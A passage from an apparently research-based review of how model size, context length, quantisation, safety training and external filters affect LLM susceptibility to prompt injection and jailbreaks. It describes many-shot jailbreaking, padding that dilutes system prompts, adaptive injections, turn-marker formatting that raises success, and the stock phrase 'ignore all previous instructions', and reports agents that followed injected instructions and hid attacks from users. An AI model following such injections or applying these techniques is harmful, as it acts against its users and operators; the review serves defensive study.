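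Repeating the user's request after the data remained effective on the long texts for all three models. This fits the idea that distance matters, although the repeated request also differs in wording from the reminder. The advantage shrank against an adaptive attack, in which Phan and colleagues placed two injections at opposite ends of the text and worded them to match its topic. On the 70B model, the ASR rose from 16.3% on short texts to 39.8% on long ones with the repeated request, and from 61.1% to 98.3% with the reminder.

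The benchmark tests only one long context length, and its padding is ordinary prose on the same topic. An attacker who chose the padding might weaken the rules more.

Long text can also hide an injection from software that screens the input. Geng, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *PISanitizer* that detectors designed for short inputs became less accurate on long ones because the injection made up such a small part of the text. Their defence has a separate model follow any instructions in the text, then removes the tokens that received the most attention, which brought the ASR close to zero in their tests. Phan and colleagues instead keep only the passages most relevant to the user's question. With this defence, the average ASR on the long texts was at most 1.6% for every model, but the adaptive attack raised it to 23.2% on the 70B model. Filters like these make the operator less dependent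 on the model remembering a distant rule.

### Examples that teach a pattern

Many-shot jailbreaking uses padding to teach the model a pattern, whereas the padding in the tests above was meant to be neutral. The attacker fills the input with made-up exchanges in which an assistant complies with harmful requests, then adds a real request at the end. The model tends to continue the pattern because of in-context learning, its ability to learn a task from examples in the input without any change to its weights. The same ability lets a user teach it a translation style with a few sample sentences.

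In *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), Anil and colleagues tested this on models including Claude 2.0, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B, with up to hundreds of examples. They found that the attack followed a power law. In its simplest form, this is

L(n) = C × n^(−α)

Here n is the number of examples and L is the loss (−log p) on the harmful response, so a lower L means the response is more likely. C sets the starting loss, and α sets how quickly the loss falls as examples are added. On logarithmic axes, the relationship is a straight line with slope −α.

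If C = 2 and α = 0.5 (invented values), one example gives an L of 2 and a probability of 14%, while 16 examples give an L of 0.5 and a probability of 61%. If safety training doubles C but leaves α unchanged, the attacker needs 64 examples to get back to 61%. At 100 tokens per example, the attack grows from 1,600 tokens to 6,400, which is too long for a 4,096-token window but easily fits in one of 128K. Safety training that only raises C therefore protects a model with a short window much better than one with a long window.

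The attack also often needs a shorter prompt to get a harmful response from a larger model. Anthropic's post *Many-shot jailbreaking* suggests that this may be because larger models are better at in-context learning, and reports that harmless tasks follow similar power laws. If this explanation is right, larger models are more exposed because they need fewer examples and can often fit more of them in the context window.

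This supports the claim that greater capability can increase vulnerability, but the capability here is learning from examples rather than following instructions. It also conflicts with the idea that larger models are harder to attack with padding.

### Do more examples always help the attacker?

*In-Context Representation Hijacking* (Yona, Sarid and colleagues, 2025) found a more complicated relationship with size in Gemma 3. The study used between one and 30 sentences to change how a model interprets a later request. It tested versions with 270 million, 1 billion, 4 billion and 27 billion parameters.

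The smallest models usually missed the hidden meaning and answered the literal question, so the attack failed. The attack needed fewer examples as model size increased, but larger models were also more likely to recognise and refuse the request when given many, so the most effective number of examples depended on model size. On a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, a single sentence worked best, with an average harmfulness score of 75% compared with 28% for the plain request.

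Here, unlike in many-shot jailbreaking, adding examples eventually helps the defender. The results don't contradict each other, because the two attacks work differently. In both, small models can escape an attack by failing to learn from the examples, and larger models need fewer examples. When one sentence is enough, the size of the context window hardly matters.

Anil and colleagues found that fine-tuning changed only the starting level of the power law, which raises the number of examples an attacker needs. Later work suggests that training can also flatten the slope. In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on about 4,000 conversations, including attacks followed by a proper refusal. They also tested removing the markers that separate user and assistant turns, so that an attacker has to imitate them. Each measure flattened the slope,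 and together they largely eliminated it on three of the four sets of attacks.

On the remaining set, the fine-tuned model still became slightly more vulnerable with each example. Ackerman and Panickssery estimated that the attack would start to succeed at around 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens. They describe this as four times the model's context window, which they took to be 8,192 tokens, but Llama 3.1 accepts 128K, so the attack would fit if the operator served the full window. The estimate extrapolates well beyond the 48 examples they tested, so it doesn't prove that the attack would work, but the window can't be relied on to prevent it.

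Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, add one example of a refusal after the user's request, without changing the model's weights. They developed the defence by examining the internal states of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. As the number of harmful examples rose from one to 16, the state for the same request moved from a region associated with harmful prompts to one associated with harmless prompts. They argue that the examples act like temporary fine-tuning, and that a single refusal can push the state back. Their mathematical argument relies on an approximation that assumes small changes, so the defence needs to be judged by its results. They report large reductions in ASR on models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and on commercial models. Like the repeated request in *MINE*, the refusal comes at the end of the input, where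 filler can't separate it from the response.

### Room for dilution

Displacement requires more padding in a larger window, but there is also more room for dilution and many-shot attacks. A model served with a 4,096-token window can't fit the average long text from *LC-Inj-SQuAD*, let alone 256 examples of 125 tokens each. Its software would have to reject or shorten the input, which limits these attacks but may allow displacement. A window of 32K tokens or more has room for most of the attacks described here.

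The extra risk probably doesn't keep growing in proportion to the size of the window. Neutral text of 5,000 to 20,000 tokens was enough to weaken a reminder or make some models comply more often. By 200,000 tokens, some agents became too unreliable to complete the task. Increasing the window from 4K to 32K could therefore help an attacker more than increasing it from 128K to a million, although nobody has tested this with the same model and attack. Limiting how much of the window a single web page may fill would leave less space for filler and examples, and would also guard against displacement.

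There is less evidence on model size than on length. All three open models in *Jailbreaking in the Haystack* have 7 or 8 billion parameters. *When Refusals Fail* compares models from different developers, and *LC-Inj-SQuAD* covers 3, 30 and 70 billion parameters without holding training constant. The Gemma 3 study compares sizes within one family, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, but its attack uses at most 30 sentences and comes from the user. None of these experiments measures how much neutral filler it takes to make models of different sizes in one family ignore a system prompt and follow instructions in a web page, which is the comparison needed to support premise 4.

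## What quantisation changes when the model stays the same

Most of the comparisons so far were between different models, so they can't show what lower precision does by itself. Measuring that requires running one model at several bit widths and attacking each version in the same way. Nearly all studies that have done this tested jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker and tries to get a harmful answer, so their results apply more to refusals than to prompt injection.

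### How the methods choose what to round

The common methods compress a finished model without training it further. *Jagged Robustness* (2026) attributes their popularity to how little compute this takes. The simplest is round-to-nearest, which rounds each weight separately, as in the Q4_0 example at the start.

GPTQ rounds a layer's weights in sequence and adjusts the ones it has not reached yet to make up for the error so far. It uses sample text to estimate which errors would change the layer's output most. AWQ uses sample text to find the input channels with the largest values, then scales up the weights that act on them before rounding so that those weights lose less precision. GGUF is the file format of llama.cpp, and its "K" versions mix precisions. Q4_K_M keeps most weights at 4 bits and some of the more sensitive parts at 6, while Q2_K stores many weights at 2 bits.

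None of these methods is designed to preserve refusals or the ability to tell commands from data. GPTQ and AWQ use sample text to determine what to preserve, and that text usually contains few attacks. The choice of text can affect even ordinary tasks. *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) reports that, in four of five models, changing the sample text recovered accuracy on one medical exam but lowered accuracy further on another.

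### What rounding could damage

Whether a model refuses often depends on the first few words of its reply. Suppose it gives 52% to a word that begins a refusal and 48% to one that begins a compliant answer. The scores behind these probabilities differ by ln(0.52 / 0.48), or 0.08, so a small rounding error from quantisation can reverse which word is more likely. If the probabilities are 99% and 1%, the gap is 4.6, and the same error would not change the order. Quantisation should therefore mostly affect requests where refusing and answering were almost equally likely, and it could push the model in either direction.

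Rounding could also make the model worse at distinguishing a user's instruction from one in a web page, which would raise q, the chance that it adopts an injected instruction. More errors in tool calls would lower p, the chance that it gets each step right. Together, these changes could make a quantised model look less secure than the original against a one-step payload but more secure against an eight-step one. Suppose, with invented figures, that quantisation raises q from 0.30 to 0.36 and lowers p from 0.95 to 0.90. The ASR then rises from 28.5% to 32.4% for the one-step payload and falls from 19.9% to 15.5% for the eight-step one.

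### Small changes at 8 bits, opposite ones at 4

Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, made the most careful comparison of this kind. Kaya preregistered the main tests and compared three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters with their 8-bit and 4-bit versions. The 4-bit versions used round-to-nearest in groups of 64 weights.

Kaya tested two settings. In the forced start, the model received a harmful request and the first eight tokens of a compliant reply, taken from a copy of the same model with its refusals removed, and had to continue from there. In the free start, the model received a jailbreak prompt and began the reply itself. The table shows the percentage-point change in compliance from the 16-bit original, as scored by another language model.

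| Model | 8 bits, forced start | 4 bits, forced start | 4 bits, free start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | +0.7 | +6.2 | −2.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −1.2 | 0.0 | −10.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | −1.2 | −1.6 | +3.8 |

Only two of these changes are statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests, and they go in opposite directions. The 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B continued harmful replies 24.2% of the time, up from 18.0%. The 4-bit Llama complied with 34.8% of jailbreak prompts, down from 45.0%, but it also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so it did not get better at recognising harm.

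The 8-bit results show why single examples are misleading. For Qwen2.5-3B, 8-bit rounding changed the verdict on 9.6% of the prompts, but about as many replies became harmless as became harmful, so the overall rate of harmful replies hardly changed. Someone who tried ten prompts on both versions could easily find one that drew a harmful reply only from the quantised model.

The scoring model missed harm in many replies. Kaya found this by labelling 400 pairs of replies by hand, without knowing which version had written each one. By the hand labels, the shift in Qwen2.5-3B was 19.4 points, with a 95% interval from 6.0 to 33.4, so its direction is much better established than its size.

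### Why two 4-bit files can behave differently

Kaya then tested whether any disturbance as large as 4-bit rounding would have the same effect. One test shuffled the rounding errors among the weights, which keeps their overall size but destroys their pattern. Another replaced them with random noise of the same size. These changes shifted the models' results by up to several points in either direction but had almost no effect on average.

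By contrast, reversing the sign of the real errors reversed the change in behaviour, and scaling them changed its size roughly in proportion. Errors half as large as the real ones were enough to lower Llama's compliance with jailbreak prompts by 5.8 points, though they hardly changed its predictions on harmless text. The shift therefore came from the particular errors this method made in this model.

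The number of bits is therefore a poor guide to whether quantisation changes a model's behaviour. Quantising Qwen2.5-3B to 4 bits in groups of 32 weights uses 5.0 bits per weight, counting the stored scales, and raised harmful continuations by 4.1 points. Q4_K_M uses the same space but didn't significantly change the behaviour of either affected model. AWQ reproduced the shift in Qwen2.5-3B but not the one in Llama. Loss of general ability doesn't predict the result either. Of the 4-bit formats, MXFP4 did the most damage to the models' predictions on harmless text, but it left Qwen2.5-3B's forced-start result almost unchanged.

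Other comparisons fit this pattern. *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* found that Qwen2.5-7B, the model family and size used in the Silent Egress experiment, kept its accuracy best at 4 bits on one medical exam but lost the most refusals (17.8%). Kaya also cites an audit by Kadadekar in which AWQ, GPTQ and 2- to 3-bit GGUF versions changed refusal rates by up to 57 points, while no Q4_K_M version changed them by more than 3 points.

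### Can quantisation make jailbreaks harder?

In *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested 59 models of up to 5 billion parameters against 12 kinds of attack. For the Qwen2.5 series, they also tested versions quantised with AWQ, 4-bit GPTQ and 8-bit GPTQ. Quantisation made these models slightly harder to jailbreak, and AWQ helped most, reducing the attack success rate by 15.9%.

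Wang and colleagues don't specify whether AWQ reduced ASR by 15.9 percentage points or by 15.9% of the original rate. The second reading is more likely. In the same passage they describe a 14% reduction for another compression technique, and their results show a fall from 43.8% to 37.6%, which is 14% of the original rate but only 6.2 points. The unquantised Qwen2.5 models had an average ASR of roughly 40%, so on the second reading AWQ would have lowered it to about 34%, which fits "slightly" better than a fall to 24% would. But they use per cent for percentage points elsewhere in their discussion of training techniques, so the second reading isn't certain.

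The improvement was greatest against attacks that use the model's gradients to search for an effective string of characters. Rounding may make this search less efficient without making the model better at refusing. Wang and colleagues suggest instead that compressing activations filters out noise that attackers exploit. This explanation is doubtful for AWQ and GPTQ, which round the weights and normally leave the activations at higher precision.

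These results don't contradict Kaya's, because the apparent effect of quantisation can depend on the attack. After quantisation, Qwen2.5-3B became more compliant only when Kaya supplied the beginning of a compliant reply. With ordinary jailbreak prompts, its estimated compliance fell slightly.

### The claim that quantised models are especially vulnerable

Li, Shen and colleagues (2026) take the opposite view in *MOMAT*. They propose a low-power filter for quantised models on small devices because, they say, quantisation leaves models "highly vulnerable to jailbreak attacks". They extend the claim to prompt injection and describe on-device quantised models as far more vulnerable than full-precision cloud models.

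In making this case, Li and colleagues rely on earlier papers rather than a measurement of their own. The results they announce in the abstract concern the filter's speed, energy use and accuracy. And the papers they cite are weaker support than the wording suggests:

- For the comparison with cloud models, they cite a 2024 paper by Egashira and colleagues. It concerns models that an attacker has prepared to misbehave after quantisation, which says little about ordinary ones.
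- For greater susceptibility to jailbreaks and injection, they cite Hong and colleagues (2024). According to *Silent Alarm* (2026), that work found that moderate 4-bit quantisation sometimes preserved or even improved trustworthiness.
- For weaker alignment in general, they cite Kharinaev and colleagues (2025), who tested 66 quantised versions. Kaya's summary is that no quantisation method was consistently the safest.

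Comparing models on devices with models in the cloud also mixes the effects of precision and safeguards. Li and colleagues point out that small devices often lack the filters that cloud services run. That is a good reason to worry about these devices, but a 16-bit model on the same device would lack those filters too. *MOMAT*'s own filter examines the prompt with a separate model, so it could be useful whether or not quantisation weakens the model it protects.

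### Where refusals break down

The clearest damage appears below 4 bits. Banterhearts' *Many-Shot and Long-Context Jailbreak Susceptibility Under Quantization* (2026), also called Technical Report 140, is an independent report that has not been peer reviewed. It covers four small models at six GGUF levels, from Q8_0 at 8 bits down to Q2_K. Despite its name, Q2_K averages 3.35 bits per weight here because it mixes precisions.

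The first experiment used many-shot jailbreaking with up to 128 examples. Each cell below gives the ASR with 128 examples, from 100 attempts.

| Model | Q8_0 | Q4_K_M | Q3_K_M | Q2_K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0% | 0% | 6% | 72% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1% | 0% | 5% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4% | 0% | 4% | 26% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 40% | 45% | 53% | 99% |

Banterhearts compared each lower quantisation level with Q8_0 for every model and number of examples, a total of 100 comparisons. After correction for multiple tests, 15 showed a significant increase in ASR, 13 of them at Q2_K and two at Q3_K_M. For Qwen at Q2_K, a single example was enough to give an ASR of 85%, compared with 2% at Q8_0.

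With 128 examples, the larger Llama models lost less at Q2_K than the smaller ones. But with 16 examples the rates were 62%, 0% and 46% in order of size, so the results don't establish that larger models lose less from quantisation.

The format of the attack mattered more than the step from 8 to 4 bits. Half the attempts put all the examples into one user message as plain text. The other half sent them as separate user and assistant messages through the API, which wraps each one in the model's real turn markers. Against Qwen at Q8_0, attacks with 128 examples succeeded 2% of the time as plain text and 78% as separate messages. At Q4_K_M, the rates were 4% and 86%. Against Llama-3.1-8B at Q2_K, plain text never succeeded, but 16 examples sent as separate messages succeeded 92% of the time.

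An attacker who can only write a web page is normally limited to plain text, so the averages in the table overstate the threat from such a page to most of these models. One exception is Llama-3.2-1B at Q2_K, where 16 examples worked better as plain text (72% compared with 52%).

The second experiment is closer to the dilution attacks of the previous section. Banterhearts placed harmless text of varying length before a single harmful request. Each cell gives the ASR with about 500 tokens of this text, then with about 4,000. Each rate is based on 50 requests.

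| Model | Q8_0 | Q4_K_M | Q3_K_M | Q2_K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0% → 2% | 0% → 4% | 0% → 2% | 20% → 52% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 10% → 4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 2% | 4% → 12% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6% → 8% | 10% → 20% | 12% → 34% | 62% → 100% |

For Qwen, the longer text raised the ASR by 2 points at Q8_0, 10 at Q4_K_M and 22 at Q3_K_M, which suggests that lower precision makes padding more effective. However, the rise at Q4_K_M comes from only five requests. For Llama-3.2-3B at Q2_K, the longer text lowered the ASR.

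The report has no 16-bit baseline, so any damage from Q8_0 itself would go undetected. Banterhearts calls the Llama models "immune" above Q3_K_M, but zero successes in 100 attempts are compatible with a true rate of up to about 3.6%. Only eight of the 100 comparisons met the report's own test for equivalence with Q8_0. The scoring model, a 7B version of Qwen2.5, is from the same family as one of the four models tested. Its verdicts agreed with a simple search for refusal phrases 96.0% of the time at Q8_0 but only 63.5% at Q2_K.

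The longest prompts had about 12,350 tokens, three times Ollama's default window on a 12 GB graphics card like the one Banterhearts used, so the results for 64 and 128 examples are sound only if the window was longer than the default. A short window is unlikely to explain the jump at Q2_K, which also appears with far shorter prompts.

### Rounding the cache instead of the weights

Quantising the key–value cache to save memory can also affect refusals. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) tested nine models with caches at six different bit widths and found no width that was safe for all of them.

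In one part of the study, which used 63 prompts, the percentages for DeepSeek-7B imply that the model refused 17 of 19 harmful requests with a 16-bit cache. They also imply that all 17 refusals remained at 8, 6 and 5 bits, while one changed at 4 bits, 11 at 3 bits and 13 at 2 bits. The sharp drop below 4 bits resembles the one Banterhearts found for weights, though 17 requests are a small sample.

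Rounding the cache may do more damage on a long web page, because more of the input is stored in rounded form. The comparison across all nine models used AdvBench, whose harmful requests are about a sentence long, so it can't confirm this. Whether a 4-bit cache makes a distant system prompt easier to override is still unknown.

### Injection and tasks with several steps

No published study appears to have tested indirect injection against the same model at several ordinary bit widths. The closest is *AGENTQ* (2026), which includes an agent that reads an attacker's text in a search result. But that agent, like the models in *Mind the Gap* (2025), had been deliberately tampered with to misbehave once quantised, and it misbehaved even when the search result was clean.

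Refusal tests don't show whether a model resists injected instructions. A request to send a file to a certain address isn't harmful in itself, so a model that refuses every question about explosives may still follow such a request from a web page. Tests of code models don't show this either. *Smaller = Weaker?* (2025) found that quantised code models of 350 million to 33 billion parameters were often more robust to adversarial prompts than the originals, but it tested how well they write code when someone alters the task description. A model could do well on that test and still be unable to tell whose instructions it is following.

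*Quantization Effects on Tool-Failure Recovery Vary Across Prompts and Evaluation Designs* (2026) provides some evidence on multi-step execution. It compared 8-bit and 4-bit agents that had to recover when a tool failed, using two models and five versions of the prompt. The 8-bit Qwen agent recovered 50 percentage points less often than the 4-bit one with one prompt and 35 points more often with another. The 8-bit Llama agent had a clear advantage with only one prompt.

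When the measure also included ordinary task mistakes, the 8-bit Llama agent did better with all five prompts, and with two of them its lead was statistically significant, at about 28 points. A 4-bit model may therefore fail at some long payloads that its 8-bit version would complete. But the study looked at accidental faults rather than attacks, and the effect on p depends too much on the prompt to be predicted from the bit width.

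When comparing large and small models, 8-bit precision is a minor concern, since the tests of refusals found no consistent change there. At 4 bits, rounding can raise or lower a model's compliance by around ten points, though Q4_K_M has so far had less effect than some other formats of similar size. Rounding alone could therefore have produced or hidden a difference as large as the 4.5-point drop in ASR between the 7B and the 4-bit 14B model in the Qwen-2.5 scan. At Q2_K, and with 2- or 3-bit caches, a model can lose enough refusals to outweigh the effect of most differences in model size. A small model at that precision may well be easy to attack, but the same model at 4 bits might not be.

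## Training, safeguards and size in deployed models

A large model hosted by a company differs from a small one on a home computer in more than precision. The company has often trained its model to resist injection and added software that catches some of the attacks the training misses. These defences are the basis for the opposing view that the largest deployed models are often the hardest to inject.

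A large model can be more vulnerable to injected instructions than a small one and still be safer when deployed with safeguards. Suppose, with invented figures, that a large model follows 40% of injected instructions and a small one follows 20%. If a filter removes nine out of ten injections before they reach the large model, its rate falls to 4%, one fifth of the unprotected small model's rate.

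### What developers add to a model

Instruction-hierarchy training, which OpenAI researchers described in 2024, teaches a model to rank instructions by source. The system prompt comes first, then the user, then text from tools and web pages. The training examples contain conflicts between these levels, and the model learns to follow the higher one. In the running example, it would learn not to let text on a web page override the rule against sending out user data.

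In adversarial training, developers search for injections that succeed against the model, pair each one with the response the model should have given, retrain the model and search again. The attackers can be people or another model. According to *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, evaluators of frontier models have used Shade, a trained attacker made by Gray Swan.

System-level safeguards work outside the model. A filter can scan a page before the model reads it, and a second check can inspect each tool call. The software can also ask the user to confirm an action, or track where data came from and stop private data from reaching an unknown address.

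Someone who downloads a small model gets whatever resistance its developer trained into the weights, but none of the filters a hosting company runs. The file also stays the same when researchers discover a new attack, whereas a company can retrain its hosted model or update its filters.

An operator can make up for some of this with little effort. *INFUSE*, the benchmark of agents that work through a command line, tested defences on five models, using 20 attacks and up to ten tasks on which agents were especially vulnerable. Adding explicit warnings about injection to the prompt lowered the average ASR from 58.2% to 14.3%, and Qwen3-4B, a small open model, had the lowest rate (1.4%). Labels marking where each piece of text came from lowered the average by 32.5 percentage points. Two separate guard models lowered it much less, to about 44%. With the warnings, Gemma-3-12B's completion rate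 on users' tasks fell by 16.9 points, while one Gemini model's rose by 42.4 points.

### Small models on real web pages

The best direct evidence for the opposing view comes from injections that website owners and others had already published. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses and two services that scan internet servers, and confirmed 15,387 injections. They then took 100 pages, each with a different injection, and asked 13 models to summarise each page in four formats. They checked all 5,200 results by hand.

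| Class of model | Models tested | Followed the injection | Failed with an error | Pointed out the injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, up to 8B | 3 | 4.2% | 16.2% | 4.8% |
| Medium, 8B to 70B | 5 | 0.6% | 14.2% | 20.7% |
| Large, 70B and above | 3 | 1.2% | 12.0% | 13.8% |
| Closed, size not public | 2 | 0.6% | 3.9% | 25.1% |

The small models followed the injection several times as often as the others. These rates count errors as failed attacks. Excluding runs that ended in errors raises the small models' rate from 4.2% to 5.0% and hardly changes the others. Most errors occurred when the model was given a page's full source code or the server's raw response, which could exceed its context window. The small models produced 195 errors, which would be about a third of their 600 runs in these two formats if all of them occurred there.

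The format of the page also made a large difference. Across all models, the injection worked in 3.9% of runs when the page arrived as plain text, 1.1% when it arrived as source code, and 0.2% when it arrived as a raw server response. For small models, the rate on plain text was 8.0%. Khodayari and colleagues explain that source code reveals that the text was hidden, while in plain text the injection looks like part of the article. This is a problem for anyone running a model with a short context window, because stripping a page to plain text is the obvious way to make it fit.

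The comparison is limited evidence about the effect of size. The small class had only three models, so a single weak one could account for most of its 50 successful injections. The large models did slightly worse than the medium ones, but the difference, 14 successful injections in 1,200 runs against 12 in 2,000, could be chance. Nearly all the injections tried to override the model's task outright, many with the phrase "ignore all previous instructions", which developers have had years to train against. Many also asked for something simple, such as printing random numbers, so the test mostly measures whether a model adopts an injected instruction and provides little evidence about whether it would complete a long payload.

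In six runs, the model pointed out the malicious instruction but followed it anyway, for example by warning about the page in the response style the instruction specified.

### Rebuilding reported incidents

*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) tested more consequential actions, such as sending payments and deleting files. Its system, ROGUE-AI, rebuilds reported agent failures in an offline simulation and pairs each with a control that lacks only the suspected cause. For an injection, the control replaces the injected text with neutral text of the same length. A program then checks the files, sent mail and other records to determine whether harm occurred, without relying on the agent's account.

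The table gives the share of sessions that ended in harm. The first column covers 43 simulations in which the agent followed an instruction from an untrusted source, and the second covers 13 in which a tool or software package was itself malicious. Each model ran three times in each simulation.

| Model | Untrusted instruction | Untrusted component |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 7% | 49% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 9% | 73% |
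| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 62% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 22% | 62% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 28% | 67% |

The difference between the columns suggests that the low rates on the left come from something specific to injected instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never caused harm by following an injected instruction, but it caused harm in 62% of sessions with a malicious component. If general competence or caution had prevented the harm from injected instructions, it should also have prevented more of the harm from malicious components. Training against injection is the more likely cause, although a malicious component may also give the agent fewer signs that something is wrong.

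Wang and colleagues also found that older or weaker models reproduced some incidents that these five did not. They took 51 simulations in which none of the five had caused harm and ran them unchanged on four other models: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. At least one of the four caused harm in 23 of the simulations. In one of these, Llama-3.1-8B repeated a mistaken transfer of $441,000 from a digital wallet.

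This fits the opposing view but is weak evidence about the effect of size. The 23 incidents include failures other than injection, and one of the older models has 70 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues ran the older models because the current ones had not failed, so the result can't show how often the older models would have resisted where the newer ones failed.

### Size across many models

Public competitions provide far more attempts, from people who can change an attack when it fails. In 2025, Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute ran a month-long contest with almost 2,000 participants, 22 models and 44 scenarios. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), the participants made about 1.8 million attempts and succeeded more than 62,000 times. Every model failed at least once in every type of scenario. The paper describes GPT-4.5 as roughly ten times the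 size of GPT-4o, but GPT-4.5 was not correspondingly more robust. Attacks succeeded at quite different rates against o3-mini and o4-mini, although the two models had similar capabilities.

In the 2026 competition, which concentrated on indirect injection, 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models. The ASR ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, both large commercial models. Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had an ASR of 4.8%, although it and Gemini 2.5 Pro both score about 85% on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. The paper concludes that a model's family and training matter more than its capability. Some of its authors work for companies whose models were in the contest, but participants did not know which model they were attacking.

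Across the 13 models, the correlation between GPQA score and ASR was −0.31, so more capable models tended to be slightly harder to attack. The correlation was not statistically significant, and with so few models the 95% interval is wide, from about −0.74 to +0.29. The results are consistent with either a strong tendency for more capable models to be harder to attack or a modest tendency for them to be easier to attack.

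Within the Claude family, the attack success rate fell as model size increased, from 1.3% for Haiku 4.5 to 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.5. The organisers had turned off extended reasoning for Opus and Sonnet but not for Haiku, so size was not the only difference between them. If reasoning helps a model resist injection, the gap would have been wider with Haiku's reasoning also turned off.

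*Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys et al., 2025) compared 34 models on a benchmark called b³. The researchers collected 194,331 attacks through an online game and ran the 210 strongest in ten simulated applications with three levels of defence, repeating each test five times. A model's score is the average success of these attacks, from 0 to 1. Within six model families, larger versions resisted the attacks no better than smaller ones when reasoning was off, and sometimes resisted them less well. With reasoning on, larger models were modestly more resistant, mostly between the tiny versions and the next size up.

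Reasoning improved most models' scores. Only Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5-nano, both very small versions, did worse with it. Bazinska and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain size to benefit. Reasoning helped less in the 2025 competition, where it made Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly more robust and hardly affected o3-mini.

Claude Haiku 4.5 with reasoning was the safest model in b³, ahead of the larger Sonnet 4.5, but Sonnet was more robust than Haiku in the 2026 competition. Because the two tests ranked these models in opposite orders, neither ranking reliably shows how size affects robustness.

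*INFUSE* also finds that trends differ between model families. Each cell gives the ASR as scored by the language model judge, then by the fixed check.

| Family | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 3B and 8B | 29.9% / 16.2% | 22.0% / 13.9% |
| Gemma 3, 12B and 27B | 18.7% / 11.8% | 13.8% / 9.8% |
| Qwen2.5, 14B and 32B | 20.9% / 14.6% | 25.7% / 18.4% |
| GPT-5-Nano and GPT-5 | 8.4% / 5.6% | 26.3% / 25.8% |

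The larger model is safer in the first two families and more vulnerable in the other two. The GPT-5 pair fits the original argument well. GPT-5 often treated an injected instruction as a step required for the user's task, carried it out and then finished the task, which it did in 94.3% of attacked runs. The later GPT-5.4 did equally well on users' tasks without an attack, but its ASR was 12.6% when judged by the language model and 19.6% when judged by the fixed check. A highly capable model can therefore have a lower ASR than GPT-5, though the size of the improvement depends on the judging method.

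*Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (Wang, 2026) provides weaker evidence. Wang planted false facts, preferences and instructions in agents' prompts and tools, using 20 models with 1.5 billion to a trillion parameters. The share of responses affected ranged from 20% for the smallest model, a Qwen coding model, to 100% for Llama-3.1-8B. The largest model, Kimi K2, was at 50%.

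Only seven of these models went through the same test procedure. Wang fitted a line to their results, relating the rate to the logarithm of model size, and it explained 25% of the variation (p = 0.256). With seven models, a line has to explain about 57% to be statistically significant, so the test could easily miss a real effect. Wang reports that the test did not detect an effect of size and does not treat this as evidence that there is none. Some of the planted text was also in the system prompt, which a model is supposed to obey, so following it doesn't show that the model mistook an attacker's instructions for its operator's.

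### How scoring changes the ranking

These studies disagree partly because they define a successful attack differently. In the 2026 competition, the agent usually had to take the harmful action and also hide the attack from the user. The paper reports how often agents that took the action also hid the attack, and dividing the attack success rate by that share gives a rough rate for the action alone.

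| Model | ASR | Share of harmful actions that also passed the check on the answer | Harmful action alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | 23.7% | about 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0% | 37.1% | about 3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.3% | 41.9% | about 3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% | 53% | about 16% |

Haiku's attack success rate is 2.6 times that of Opus, but Haiku took the harmful action only about 1.5 times as often. Much of the gap is because Opus was more likely to reveal what it had done. Disclosure helps a user who can still reverse a booking, but it doesn't help once the agent has sent an access key.

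The 2025 and 2026 competitions also used different denominators for their overall success rates. The 2026 competition divided its 8,648 successes by all attempts, which gives 3.2%. Dividing by only the 67,634 attempts that participants submitted for judging gives 12.8%. The 2025 competition divided by user sessions and reported 12.7%, although only about 3.4% of its attempts succeeded. Most of the difference between the reported 12.7% and 3.2% therefore comes from how the organisers counted, so it does not show that models became four times safer in a year.

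Cost limits can also make a model look safe. In *INFUSE*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 has the lowest ASR of all 19 models, 3.2%, when the language model judges success. But many of its runs hit a spending cap and ended early, and *INFUSE* warns against reading the figure as robustness. Under the fixed check its ASR was 11.4%, and six other models had lower rates. Attacks that fail because a run was interrupted resemble the failures through incompetence described earlier.

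It can also be hard to tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a separate safeguard. When Wang and colleagues ran ROGUE-AI on Claude Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic's safety filter returned empty replies in 30 of the 108 simulations. They excluded these, along with 15 affected by a set-up error, and found harm in 12% of sessions in the remaining simulations. Counting the empty replies as successful resistance would have lowered this rate, but the resistance would have come from the filter rather than the model. The b³ benchmark has the same problem on a larger scale. Bazinska and colleagues tested closed models with their companies' safeguards in place, but tested open models without any. The closed models were generally safer, but it is unclear from these results how much of the advantage comes from the model weights rather than the safeguards.

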